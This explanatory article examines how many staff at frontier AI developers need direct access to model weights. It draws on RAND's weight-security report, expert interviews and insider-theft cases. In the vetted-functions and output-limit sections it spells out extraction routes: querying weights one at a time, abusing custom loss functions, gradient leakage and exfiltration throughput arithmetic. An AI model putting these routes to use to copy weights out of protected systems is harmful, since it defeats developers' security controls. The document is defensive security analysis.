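# How many staff at frontier AI developers need direct access to model weights

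## What counts as access to model weights, and where the dispute began

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the program predicts the text well. The model's abilities, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, are stored in the weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

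Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly keep their weights private, but some of their staff work with the weights directly. An employee who can read the weights can copy them. So can anyone who steals that employee's password, or who bribes or threatens the employee into helping. Security specialists call all of this insider risk. A developer would therefore like as few employees as possible to have this access without stopping the work, but experts disagree about how few that is. Some say a few tens. Others would allow somewhat more people access through channels that make copying hard, and still others think cuts on this scale are unnecessary or unworkable.

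### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on weights rather than a developer's other assets largely because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Producing them takes data, engineering talent and a great deal of computing. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who stole the weights would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need hardware and knowledge of the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights plug into, though RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture.

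Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that most safeguards stop mattering once someone else has the model's weights. A developer that watches its own service for dangerous requests cannot watch a copy on another person's machines. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

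Nobody can call a copy back, either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. (Where a developer chooses to publish its weights, there is nothing left to guard and the question of who may read them lapses.)

The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND estimated that the frontier models of 2024 took up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. Moving one terabyte takes more than two hours over a connection running at a full gigabit per second, and a transfer of that size stands out to anyone watching the network. The text of a long document takes up perhaps a megabyte, a millionth of a terabyte, so it fits in an email, and an engineer who has read it can remember the gist. Training methods and design tricks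 are more like the document than the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this know-how.

The size of model weights protects them less than it seems to. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so a thief could take just a quarter or so of the data. Part of the model might also be enough for some purposes. RAND therefore advised developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. By that measure, a terabyte of weights becomes 100 gigabytes or less, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Size also helps only if a developer knows where its copies are. Nevo wanted every copy kept inside a system that controls and records access, with none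 on people's laptops. In August 2024, he did not think that AI companies had done this comprehensively.

### A ladder of access

People who argue about "access to the weights" can mean very different things by it. In one sense, as Nevo remarked to Rodriguez and Harris, everyone who types a question into a chatbot has access, though through a very narrow interface. The levels of access below range from that to the ability to make new copies of the weights.

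| Kind of access | What the person can do | What stands between the person and a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Put text in and get text back | The person sees only the answers |
| Restricted interface | Use or change the model through functions that security staff have vetted | The functions do not give out the weight values |
| Output-limited access | Run any code on the weights in a secured environment | A cap on how much data can leave |
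| Isolated-network access | Work freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connection | The room, which no storage device may enter or leave |
| Direct access | Read the weight values as data | Rules, monitoring and the person's honesty |
| Copy authority | Create another full copy | Whatever approval and record-keeping the developer requires |

Developers give outsiders access to models through prompts. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that third parties use its most capable models through an API (a connection over which other software sends requests), and that it shares the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models with no one outside the company except its partner Microsoft. It is unsettled whether a model's answers alone could ever reveal its weights. The experts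 Nevo's team spoke to ranged from those who expected this to be trivial to those who called it mathematically impossible.

A restricted interface should be checked for what each function reveals when someone calls it a billion times. RAND gives the example of code that reads out one weight by its position in the file. The code looks harmless, but a user who runs it for every position gets the whole model.

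Researchers who use model weights on an isolated network are hard to classify. A researcher in a sealed room on such a network can read the weights as freely as an engineer with the file on an ordinary server, but she cannot take them out, beyond what she can memorise or write down. She has direct access if the concern is whether she can do her research, but mostly lacks it if the concern is theft. A developer that moved 300 researchers from ordinary servers into such rooms could reasonably report either that all 300 have direct access or that none do. It is clearer to reserve "direct access" for people who can read the weights and copy them out, and to count the people in sealed rooms separately.

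Copy authority is permission to approve new copies of a model's weights. A developer needs new copies when it sets up a data centre or duplicates a model for its customers, and the person who approves them may never look at the weights. The problem is that an engineer with direct access can make a copy without that authority.

Nevo's remarks show how much the count depends on which level of access is meant. He told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously, and that this was far too many. He then granted that labs do, in some sense, need hundreds of people to have access to do their jobs. The two statements are consistent only if "access" means something different in each. He wants to reduce the number of people who can read the full file, and many of the hundreds who need some access might be able to use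 a narrower interface instead.

### Standing access and access for a limited time

A headcount also depends on whether access is standing or temporary. Standing access lasts until somebody withdraws it, while temporary access expires after a task or a fixed period unless somebody renews it. RAND wanted no one to have persistent access once a developer sets out to stop insiders, and gave periodic renewal of permissions as an example of how to do this.

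Suppose 200 researchers each need the weights for one week a year, with those weeks spread evenly across the calendar. Standing permissions would let all 200 read the file on any given day, while week-long permissions would let only about four. A hacker trying to steal a password that works today would then have about four useful targets instead of 200. A foreign intelligence service willing to recruit someone and wait would still have 200, because each researcher will eventually get a week of access. Temporary access therefore helps a good deal against stolen credentials but does little against patient recruitment, unless someone checks why each person wants access.

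### RAND's study

*Securing AI Model Weights* came out in May 2024, following an interim report in 2023. Nevo wrote it with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. A primary source was interviews with 32 experts, according to the methodology chapter (31 according to the conclusion): eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government national security personnel who specialise in information security, six prominent experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The team also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, and held workshops where experts could debate in person how feasible each kind of attack was for each kind of attacker. It consulted experts on its recommendations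 in repeated rounds and looked for a reasonable compromise where their comments conflicted.

Interviewing experts is a sensible way to learn how attackers steal files, but a weaker way to learn how many people need them. By RAND's own breakdown, 22 of the 32 interviewees were security specialists of some kind, so at most ten came mainly from building or studying models. RAND did not measure researchers' work, examine logs of who opened the weights and why, or test a restricted interface with a working team. Its published interview questions cover attacks, defences and how much defences reduce productivity. None is about how many people need access, though the interviews were informal and the follow-up discussion may well have covered it.

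Much of the later argument rests on RAND's claim that "most use cases do not require flexible read access to the full weights", for which it gave neither a source nor a count. The claim is plausible, since serving customers is a very common use and requires only text input and output. But the share of uses that require access is a poor guide to the number of people who need it, because a small share of the uses could occupy a large share of the research staff. The claim is also about what the work requires in principle. RAND acknowledged that in practice many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), gave users full access to the weights.

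RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

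Limiting the number of people with access becomes pressing at SL3. Under SL2, the full development team may have access because the developer is not yet trying to stop attacks by insiders. Under SL3, even authorised users lose ordinary read access and must work through one of three kinds of protected interface. The maximum number of people allowed ranges from 20 to 100, depending on the kind of access.

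### The disagreement among the experts

RAND singled out the number of authorised people as a point of disagreement. Some of its experts strongly asserted that the weights cannot be secure unless developers cut this number aggressively, for example to "the low tens". Others replied that such a cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified. Each of these objections needs different evidence. The cut is unnecessary if other defences protect the weights well enough, and infeasible if the work requires more people. Even a useful and feasible cut could be unjustified if the models are not dangerous enough to warrant the lost productivity.

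RAND does not say how many experts took each side, or whether the split was between the security staff and everyone else. Its report is good evidence that informed people disagreed, but it does not show which view most of them held.

The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it. RAND therefore listed cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights among its urgent priorities for frontier developers, but gave no target figure.

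RAND proposed resolving the dispute by making each person's access less dangerous. It argued that with tighter interfaces, a developer can give up much less productivity for the same security. Experts disagreed about this too. Some thought that limiting the output of systems holding the weights was extremely useful for prevention and would hardly disturb legitimate work. Others thought such limits were ineffective and would severely harm that work. If the sceptics are right, researchers who want to run their own code on the weights must use either the sealed room or direct access, and the question of how many of them need direct access remains open.

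## The case for limiting access to a few tens of people

Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to "the low tens" of people. The argument for doing so is that a thief needs to compromise only one person with access. If 500 people can read the weights, the developer must be able to trust all of them and keep all their accounts secure for as long as the model is worth stealing. A mistake about one person may lose the weights for good, whereas shutting out a researcher who needs access loses some work but can be reversed by the next day.

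### How an outsider gets an employee to help

Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that intelligence services recruit people with a story that fits what they already believe. He thought AI companies tend to imagine a stranger offering an employee millions to betray her beliefs, and so wrongly conclude that their own staff are too decent to be recruited. An engineer who thinks AI should belong to everyone might be approached by a group that claims to want the same. Another who thinks the company hides too much might meet a journalist who claims only to want to check what the model can do. Even someone who fears that AI is moving too fast might be persuaded to steal a model by the argument that theft removes the company's financial incentive to build more.

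Sometimes the recruiter does not need to lie. Nevo's example was Ana Montes, who openly criticised American policy in Central America while working in a clerical job at the US Justice Department. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her, and from 1985 to 2001 she passed it secrets from inside the US intelligence community, including the identities of undercover officers.

Threats work too. Some governments jail or torture the relatives of people who refuse to cooperate, and Nevo expected the vast majority of employees to give in to such threats. A recruiter can also ask an employee for small favours that break minor rules, then threaten to report the violations. A well-resourced intelligence service could train a strong candidate and send them to apply for a job, though Nevo considered this rare and could not say how often it happens.

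Outsiders can steal the credentials of loyal employees. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026, with help from an Anthropic model. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. OpenAI says this repository does not contain model weights, but the same method would endanger any account that can open them.

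Nevo called recruiting insiders "a numbers game". No outside organisation can recruit every employee, so a developer that authorises fewer people to access its weights gives a recruiter fewer chances. He also said that much less is public about human spying than about hacking. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of how often attempts to recruit insiders succeed, and for staff at AI companies there may be no estimate at all.

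### How the risk grows with numbers

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of compromise in any year, independent of everyone else's, where compromise means that they misuse their access, give in to pressure or have their credentials stolen. The chance that none of *n* people is compromised in a year is then 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

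| People who can read the weights | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Chance over five years | Chance in a year that the weights get out, if nine in ten compromises fail to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | 9.5% |

While the group is small, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access. It grows the same way with time, so 20 people over five years are as risky as 100 people over one. The longer periods matter if the worry is misuse. Nevo said that if a model could help someone do something terrible, he would not much care that its developer had a better one a few months later. On that view, a developer has to keep guarding its old models, and it still matters who can read them.

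Nevo's own calculation gave a much higher risk. He asked listeners to imagine running a frontier lab with 50 employees, each of whom they were 98% confident would not steal the weights, and he doubted that any chief executive has 50 such people. The chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo said 37%), which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak.

If 2% is the right figure, though, a few tens of people is far too many. With twenty people, the chance of a leak would be one in three, and a developer could keep it below 5% only by limiting access to two. Nevo's calculation supports removing full read access from almost everyone more than it supports any particular headcount.

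The figure is also hard to reconcile with the public record. If 200 people had access, the low end of the "hundreds" Nevo said did, and each had a 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance of no leak would be under 2%. Yet the only two leaks he could name were of models whose developers had barely guarded them. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and a government that had stolen a model would have little reason to announce it. But the 98% probably describes how sure an employer can be about somebody, rather than how often such people steal. A chief executive might be only 98% sure of each of 50 employees even if all of them are honest.

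### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The risks are not independent. If everyone with access uses the same software, one flaw could expose all their accounts at once. At one extreme, either everyone is compromised or no one is, so 1,000 people are no riskier than one. At the other extreme, compromises never coincide and the individual risks add up. If each person's yearly risk is 0.1%, the risk for 20 people is therefore between 0.1% and 2%, while for 1,000 people it is between 0.1% and near certainty. This uncertainty is a reason to keep the group small, because a small group's risk stays low however the individual risks are related.

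Limiting access to a small group reduces the risk only if each person's risk stays at 0.1% after the cut, and attackers may raise it. For example, an intelligence service that could approach ten people a year and succeed with 1% of them would have a little under a 10% chance of at least one success a year, whether it chose from a group of 20 or 1,000. The cut would not reduce the risk from this attacker, because the service would concentrate on whoever was left.

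A real service, however, would look for people with debts, a grievance, or family within its reach rather than pick its ten at random. If one employee in 50 has such a weakness, a group of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, while a group of 20 has a two-in-three chance of containing none. A smaller group therefore helps most against attackers who must find an existing weakness, and least against those patient enough to create one, for example through small favours that lead to blackmail.

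A developer can also vet 20 people more thoroughly than 1,000, and check more often that their accounts are secure. Nevo said there was a lot of evidence that when someone has been recruited, the people around them usually suspect it, and that much depends on whether they report it. This supports teaching staff what to look out for however many there are, but a manager is more likely to notice a change in one of 20 people than in one of 1,000.

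Finally, a compromised employee still has to get a very large file out. The last column of the table shows the risk if nine in ten compromises fail at this stage. A group of 1,000 then carries the same risk as a group of 100 without this protection, so blocking nine removals in ten reduces the risk as much as taking access away from nine people in ten. The effects multiply, so a developer that did both would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 1%.

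The weakest point in the case for a few tens is that the arithmetic shows only that fewer people are safer, all else being equal. It does not show that shrinking the group is the most efficient way to improve security, or that 20 is a better limit than 50 or 200. The best reply is that the other defences are least reliable against the attackers who matter most. Nevo said that layers of defence work well against someone who knows one or two undisclosed software flaws, but that an attacker with 50 or 100, as a state may have, is a very big challenge. Monitoring software can fail against such an attacker, but a person who has never been able to read the weights cannot hand them over, even under pressure.

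### People who could have got in without permission

That reply assumes that people who are not on the list cannot read the weights. William Saunders, who spent three years as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that this had not been true there (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He said that for "long periods of time" there were vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

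Saunders said that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the controls on GPT-4's weights, which suggests that they did not have permission to access them. His figure therefore does not confirm Nevo's "hundreds", which referred to authorised people.

The testimony comes from one former employee, who had resigned because he had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to make responsible decisions on its own, and who was asking the Senate for outside oversight. He did not say what the vulnerabilities were, how long they lasted or whether anyone had used them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and thought outsiders could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. The details in that report concern code, research documents and internal tools, so they make Saunders's account more believable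 but do not confirm what he said about stealing models. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

If Saunders was right, OpenAI could have cut its official list to 20 names in those years and hundreds of engineers would still have been able to take the weights. Shortening the list reduces the number of people who could steal the model only if the developer already has controls that keep everybody else out.

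### What insiders are known to have taken

In the two leaks that RAND counted, somebody did release the weights themselves. The first was of Meta's original Llama model in 2023. Meta was giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it, and planned to make them public anyway. As far as he knew, one person who had the file published it. The second was in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a model made by the French company Mistral, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral had been distributing the model fairly openly to its clients. Its chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer, and responded to the upload by suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral.

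Both cases fit the claim that a file held by enough people will eventually leak, and no one had to bribe or threaten anybody. But the two companies had given the file to outsiders and did not treat a leak as a disaster, so the cases are weak evidence about a developer that keeps its weights in-house and monitors who opens them. Nevo did not think they were the kind of event his report was about.

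Two later cases involve employees of companies that did want to keep their secrets, though neither employee is known to have taken any weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains its AI models. According to the charges reported in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal account over roughly a year and secretly began working for two Chinese AI companies during that time, one of which he had founded. To avoid detection, he pasted material into Apple's note-taking app and converted the notes to PDFs. Google confronted him in December 2023, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

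According to the Justice Department's announcement, carried in Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024), the files dealt with Google's chips and data-centre software, including the system that assigns work to the chips. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024) noted that when prosecutors charged Ding, they did not allege that he had given either company specific stolen data. His case is good evidence that a trusted engineer at a frontier developer may spend months copying secrets for his own gain, but poor evidence that he could have done the same with weights. The thousands of pages he stole are tiny beside a weights file, which is measured in terabytes and can't be pasted into a note-taking app.

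In the most recent case, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI the year before, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. The case has not yet gone to trial. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card and said it had no indications of him "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data".

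Prosecutors later said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). They also said that he had photographed a confidential partnership document and uploaded some files to Dropbox (UA.News, *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities*). It is unclear what he meant to do with any of it. Prosecutors first told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets, but a week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on bail, remarking that there was "no spy story" for now. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

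In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported that researchers thought the case showed a need for AI companies to control more tightly what employees can access. That may well be right about sensitive information in general, but the case provides almost no evidence about weights, since a microphone cannot pick them up. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan had no authority to enter the bugged room, which only executives and their assistants could book. If they are right, OpenAI already had a short list of people allowed into the room, and an engineer who was not on it got in anyway, so he was not abusing access that the company had given him.

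## The case for capped access through restricted interfaces

The argument for limiting access to a few tens of people assumes that anyone with access can take the whole file. RAND's own appendix on SL3 addresses this by barring everyone, however trusted, from reading the weights directly. People who need more than ordinary prompts must use software, or work in rooms, that make copying the weights slow or difficult.

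RAND then caps the number of people who may use the riskier channels. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits output, at most 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. RAND does not say whether one person can belong to several groups, so the combined maximum could be anywhere from 100 people, if the two smaller groups fall entirely within the largest, to 170, if no groups overlap.

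RAND puts the number of staff with direct access, in the strict sense, at zero. Even the 20 need approval from several people, including a senior executive, to make each new copy of the weights, and the copy has to stay inside the access-control system.

RAND sets no maximum for people who use only functions that the security team has vetted. It asks that they have "a concrete need" for anything more flexible than ordinary use of the model. A developer with 1,000 researchers could therefore meet the benchmark without denying any of them access, if the vetted functions cover what most of them do.

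### How the limits tighten from SL2 to SL5

| Level | Who may work with the weights | What makes copying hard |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | The full relevant development team | Storage on servers rather than laptops, hardware security keys, and logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Up to 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the channel; no cap for vetted functions | One of three protected designs |
| SL4 | As at SL3 | Hardware that limits output over every connection, for example to 5% of the size of the weights a year |
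| SL5 | As at SL3, but nobody works alone | Either an isolated network that at most 50 GB a month may leave, or sealed devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights |

At SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server for her own use, as long as the copy has the same protection. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks at this level. The change at SL3 is abrupt because a whole development team loses the ability to read the weights. Above SL3, RAND keeps the same caps and further restricts the channels.

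At RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), special-purpose chips that cannot run arbitrary code control every connection to the machines that hold the weights. They accept simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. A researcher outside therefore seems to have no way to upload her own code. One of RAND's two options for SL5 goes further and puts the weights inside sealed devices, but RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

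Outside estimates put the leading developers at or approaching SL3. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges their security broadly equivalent to SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Neither estimate is evidence that any developer applies RAND's caps.

### Vetted functions

RAND's first design gives people a fixed set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Someone who only wants answers from the model needs just one function, which takes in text and returns text. Training is harder to support because it changes the weights. RAND suggests splitting it into two functions.

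1. The researcher sends an input *x*, a list of numbers that represents some text.
2. The server runs the model on *x* and returns *h*, the numbers from the model's last layer. This is the forward pass.
3. On her own machine, the researcher calculates a loss *L*, a single number that measures how far *h* is from what she wanted. She also calculates the gradient ∂*L*/∂*h*, which describes how the loss would change if each number in *h* changed slightly.
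4. She sends that gradient to the server, which works backwards through the layers. This is the backward pass, and it can produce a gradient for every weight, which the server needs in order to adjust the weights.
5. The server returns only ∂*L*/∂*x*, the gradient for her input. The weights and their gradients stay where they are.

In this arrangement the researcher can choose any loss she likes, because she calculates it from *h* on her own machine, which does not hold the weights. Letting her upload the loss as code and having the server report the result would be more convenient, but RAND warned that an engineer could easily use such a function to extract the weights. Training code often adds a penalty for large weights, so a loss function may well have access to them. She could then define the loss as "the value of weight number 1", read the value the server returned, and do the same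 for weight number 2 and so on.

This is the same trick as reading weights by their position in the file. A 1 TB model that stores each weight in 16 bits has 500 billion weights, so at a million calls a second and one weight per call, she would have them all in under six days. If she rounded each weight to 4 bits and packed eight into each 32-bit answer, she would need about 17 hours.

Even the forward and backward passes may reveal information about the weights. In a model with a single layer that only multiplies the input by a table of weights, so that *h* = *Wx*, an input with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else returns a column of the table. Frontier models have many layers with more complicated steps between them, which makes it much harder to recover weights this way. But a security team has to be confident that no series of inputs would extract them, and RAND listed preventing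 extraction through gradients and model outputs among the unsolved questions for its sealed SL5 devices.

Vetting also takes time, so a researcher who thinks of a new measurement cannot run it the same day unless an approved function already performs it. RAND offered its other two designs for people who need more freedom.

### Any code, but little output

The second design lets a researcher run whatever code she likes on the weights but limits how much output comes back. RAND's example is a server with two connections, one for code and data going in and one for results coming out at no more than 400 KB an hour. RAND suggests keeping each year's total output below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights.

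For a 1 TB model, the example meets that ceiling. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the server could send out about 3.5 GB, or 0.35% of the file. RAND also describes a more generous version in which each approved researcher gets a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, "for example 50". That version exceeds the ceiling, since fifty accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the file, and even one account could take out 12 GB, or 1.2%.

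These percentages understate the danger, because a thief does not need the whole file. RAND's tenfold discount reduces the amount to protect in a 1 TB model to 100 GB. The discount is not extreme, since a thief who rounded the weights to 4 bits and took only a quarter of them would shrink the file sixteenfold, and RAND thought that might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in some models.

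| Allowance for a 1 TB model | Output in a year | Share of the full file | Time to take out 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour for the whole server | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 28 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 1.2% | Over 8 years |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |
| 1 GB a month, 100 accounts | 1,200 GB | 120% | 1 month |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 5% | 2 years |
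| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |

The table includes a row for 100 accounts because RAND caps this kind of access at 100 people, although its quota example has only 50 accounts. If all 100 people had a quota, the time needed would halve. To keep 50 accounts within 1% of a 1 TB file over a year, a developer would have to limit each to about 17 MB a month rather than 1 GB. If the 1% applies to the reduced size of 100 GB, even 400 KB an hour is too much, since it adds up to 3.5 GB a year, or 3.5% of the file.

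SL5 allows more output than SL4, but the two limits cover different things. The SL4 limit applies to data that flows continuously over cables. At SL5, people carry the data out on storage devices, each with room for at most 1% of the weights. Several people have to approve each removal, and RAND expected removals to be rare. The protection comes mostly from this approval process, and 50 GB a month would be a weak limit without it.

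RAND also remarks that researchers "cannot read more than about 100 bits per second". This makes more sense as an estimate of how fast a person can read than as a conversion of 400 KB an hour, which is about 890 bits a second. At that reading speed, a researcher using the server alone would rarely notice the limit if she only read results on a screen. A hundred researchers sharing the limit equally would each get 4 KB an hour, about a page of text.

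RAND presented all these figures as examples that security teams could reject or change, so the mismatch does not invalidate the design. It does mean a developer cannot copy the numbers and assume the weights are safe.

### What the output limit changes

Someone who recruits an engineer with direct access can get the model within hours, but someone who recruits a researcher with a monthly quota of 1 GB has to wait more than eight years for 100 GB, and by then the model would be long out of date. RAND also wants developers to extensively screen staff with access every six months, and the researcher could take 6 GB between screenings. To get all 100 GB in a year, the recruiter would need nine such researchers at once, and each additional recruit is another person who might report the approach or get caught.

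The main argument for RAND's approach over a short list of people with direct access is that it limits the damage from one betrayal. Any one of 20 people who can read the file could take all of it, while one of 100 people who can only take it out slowly would get a small part, and the developer would have time to notice.

The argument is weaker against hackers. All the accounts depend on the same software to count their output, so one flaw in it might open every account or switch off the limit. The risks from each account are therefore not independent, a problem the previous section described. To address this, RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. At SL4 it moves the limit into hardware, for instance with cables that can carry only so much data.

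The design also depends on models being large. An attacker could extract a dangerous model of only 10 GB, with an effective size of 1 GB, through the 400 KB-an-hour connection in about 104 days. RAND acknowledged that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

### The isolated network

RAND's third design is a sealed room, where a person can run any code and see any result. The developer disables USB ports, Bluetooth and other external links on the computers there, and guards check for storage devices. RAND considered this design promising for the work that needs the most freedom, but more expensive and harder to scale than the others.

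The room is secure only if people cannot carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a safe assumption for weights. Copying 100 GB of weights by hand would take about 67 million pages, at one character per 4-bit weight and 3,000 characters per page. A memory card could hold all 100 GB, however, and RAND expected that it might become harder over time to ensure that people carry no digital devices of any form.

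RAND allows only half as many people into the room as it allows to use the output-limited server. It does not explain why, but the reason may be that the developer can lose the whole model in a day if guards miss one memory card, whereas a dishonest user of the server can take only what the limit permits.

### Where 100, 50 and 20 come from

RAND gives no derivation for its three caps, either from an acceptable risk of theft or from the number of researchers whose work needs each kind of access. The caps sensibly fall as the damage one person could do rises, but caps of 200, 100 and 40 would follow the same pattern.

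The caps are also the same whatever the developer's size. A limit of 100 people is 20% of a company with 500 staff but 2% of a company with 5,000. Elsewhere at SL3, RAND adjusts for size by calling for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger.

RAND called its benchmarks a rough tool for calibration and expected them to need correction. Its experts also disagreed about the details of SL3, which some wanted a little stricter and others a little looser. The caps are best read as well-informed judgements about what a developer could tolerate. They deserve some weight, but a developer that allowed 130 people to use the output-limited server would not have crossed any known safety threshold. The server's design matters far more than the exact number of users. By the figures above, a theft would take 28 years at 400 KB an hour but two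 months with 50 monthly quotas.

### The dispute over output limits

RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits prevent theft and whether researchers could work under them. RAND did not record their reasons, but its examples show how both sides could be right about different limits. A limit of 400 KB an hour would make theft hopeless, but 100 people sharing the connection would find it very restrictive. If each person had 1 GB a month instead, many of them could work comfortably, but 50 compromised accounts could copy everything on the server in two months.

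Serving customers is a bigger problem, because the limit applies only to some channels at SL3 but to every connection at SL4, including the one that carries answers to the public. For a 1 TB model, 5% a year comes to about 1.6 KB a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four characters per token, which is far too little for a service with millions of users. RAND lets a developer keep copies of the weights at several protected sites. If each site has its own limit, the developer can serve more customers by adding sites, but an attacker who gets into many of them can also take more. RAND said the threshold needed more research.

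Some developers have nevertheless begun to limit output. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic controls how much data can leave its systems, though it does so in the network, whereas SL4 would require doing it in hardware. So at least one frontier developer has found some limit workable, but this is little help in deciding how tight a limit researchers could work under.

### Confidential computing

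RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is the next step. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrators cannot read.

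RAND set three conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights. The protected environment must withstand physical attacks. The key that decrypts the weights must never leave that environment. The environment must also run only code that has been audited and signed in advance and that returns only the model's response. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology achievable in the near term but not ready for production, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

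The gaps had not closed by March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial products are still not designed to stop physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also depends on a trusted environment in the computer's main processor, so the AI chip cannot enforce it alone. The standard calls for chips that can shut out the rest of the computer even when an attacker controls it. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will exist in time.

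They also describe an unsolved problem they call a composition attack, in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations to leak the weights. The function that returns one weight at a time has the same weakness. One possible defence, which researchers proposed in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC, is for the chip to check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that those cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This second defence needs no help from the chip maker but complicates the developer's software. Nobody yet knows whether either defence is practical for training, fine-tuning or interpretability research.

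Confidential computing fits RAND's first design well, since both depend on code approved in advance. It is much less useful to a researcher who rewrites her code every hour. Confidential computing could reduce the number of administrators and engineers able to read the weights, but it would not settle how many researchers need to run their own code.

### Later standards

The *SL5 Standard* is the most detailed successor to RAND's benchmark so far. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a first draft, and it addresses operations by the most capable states, which it compares to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It therefore does not replace the caps at SL3.

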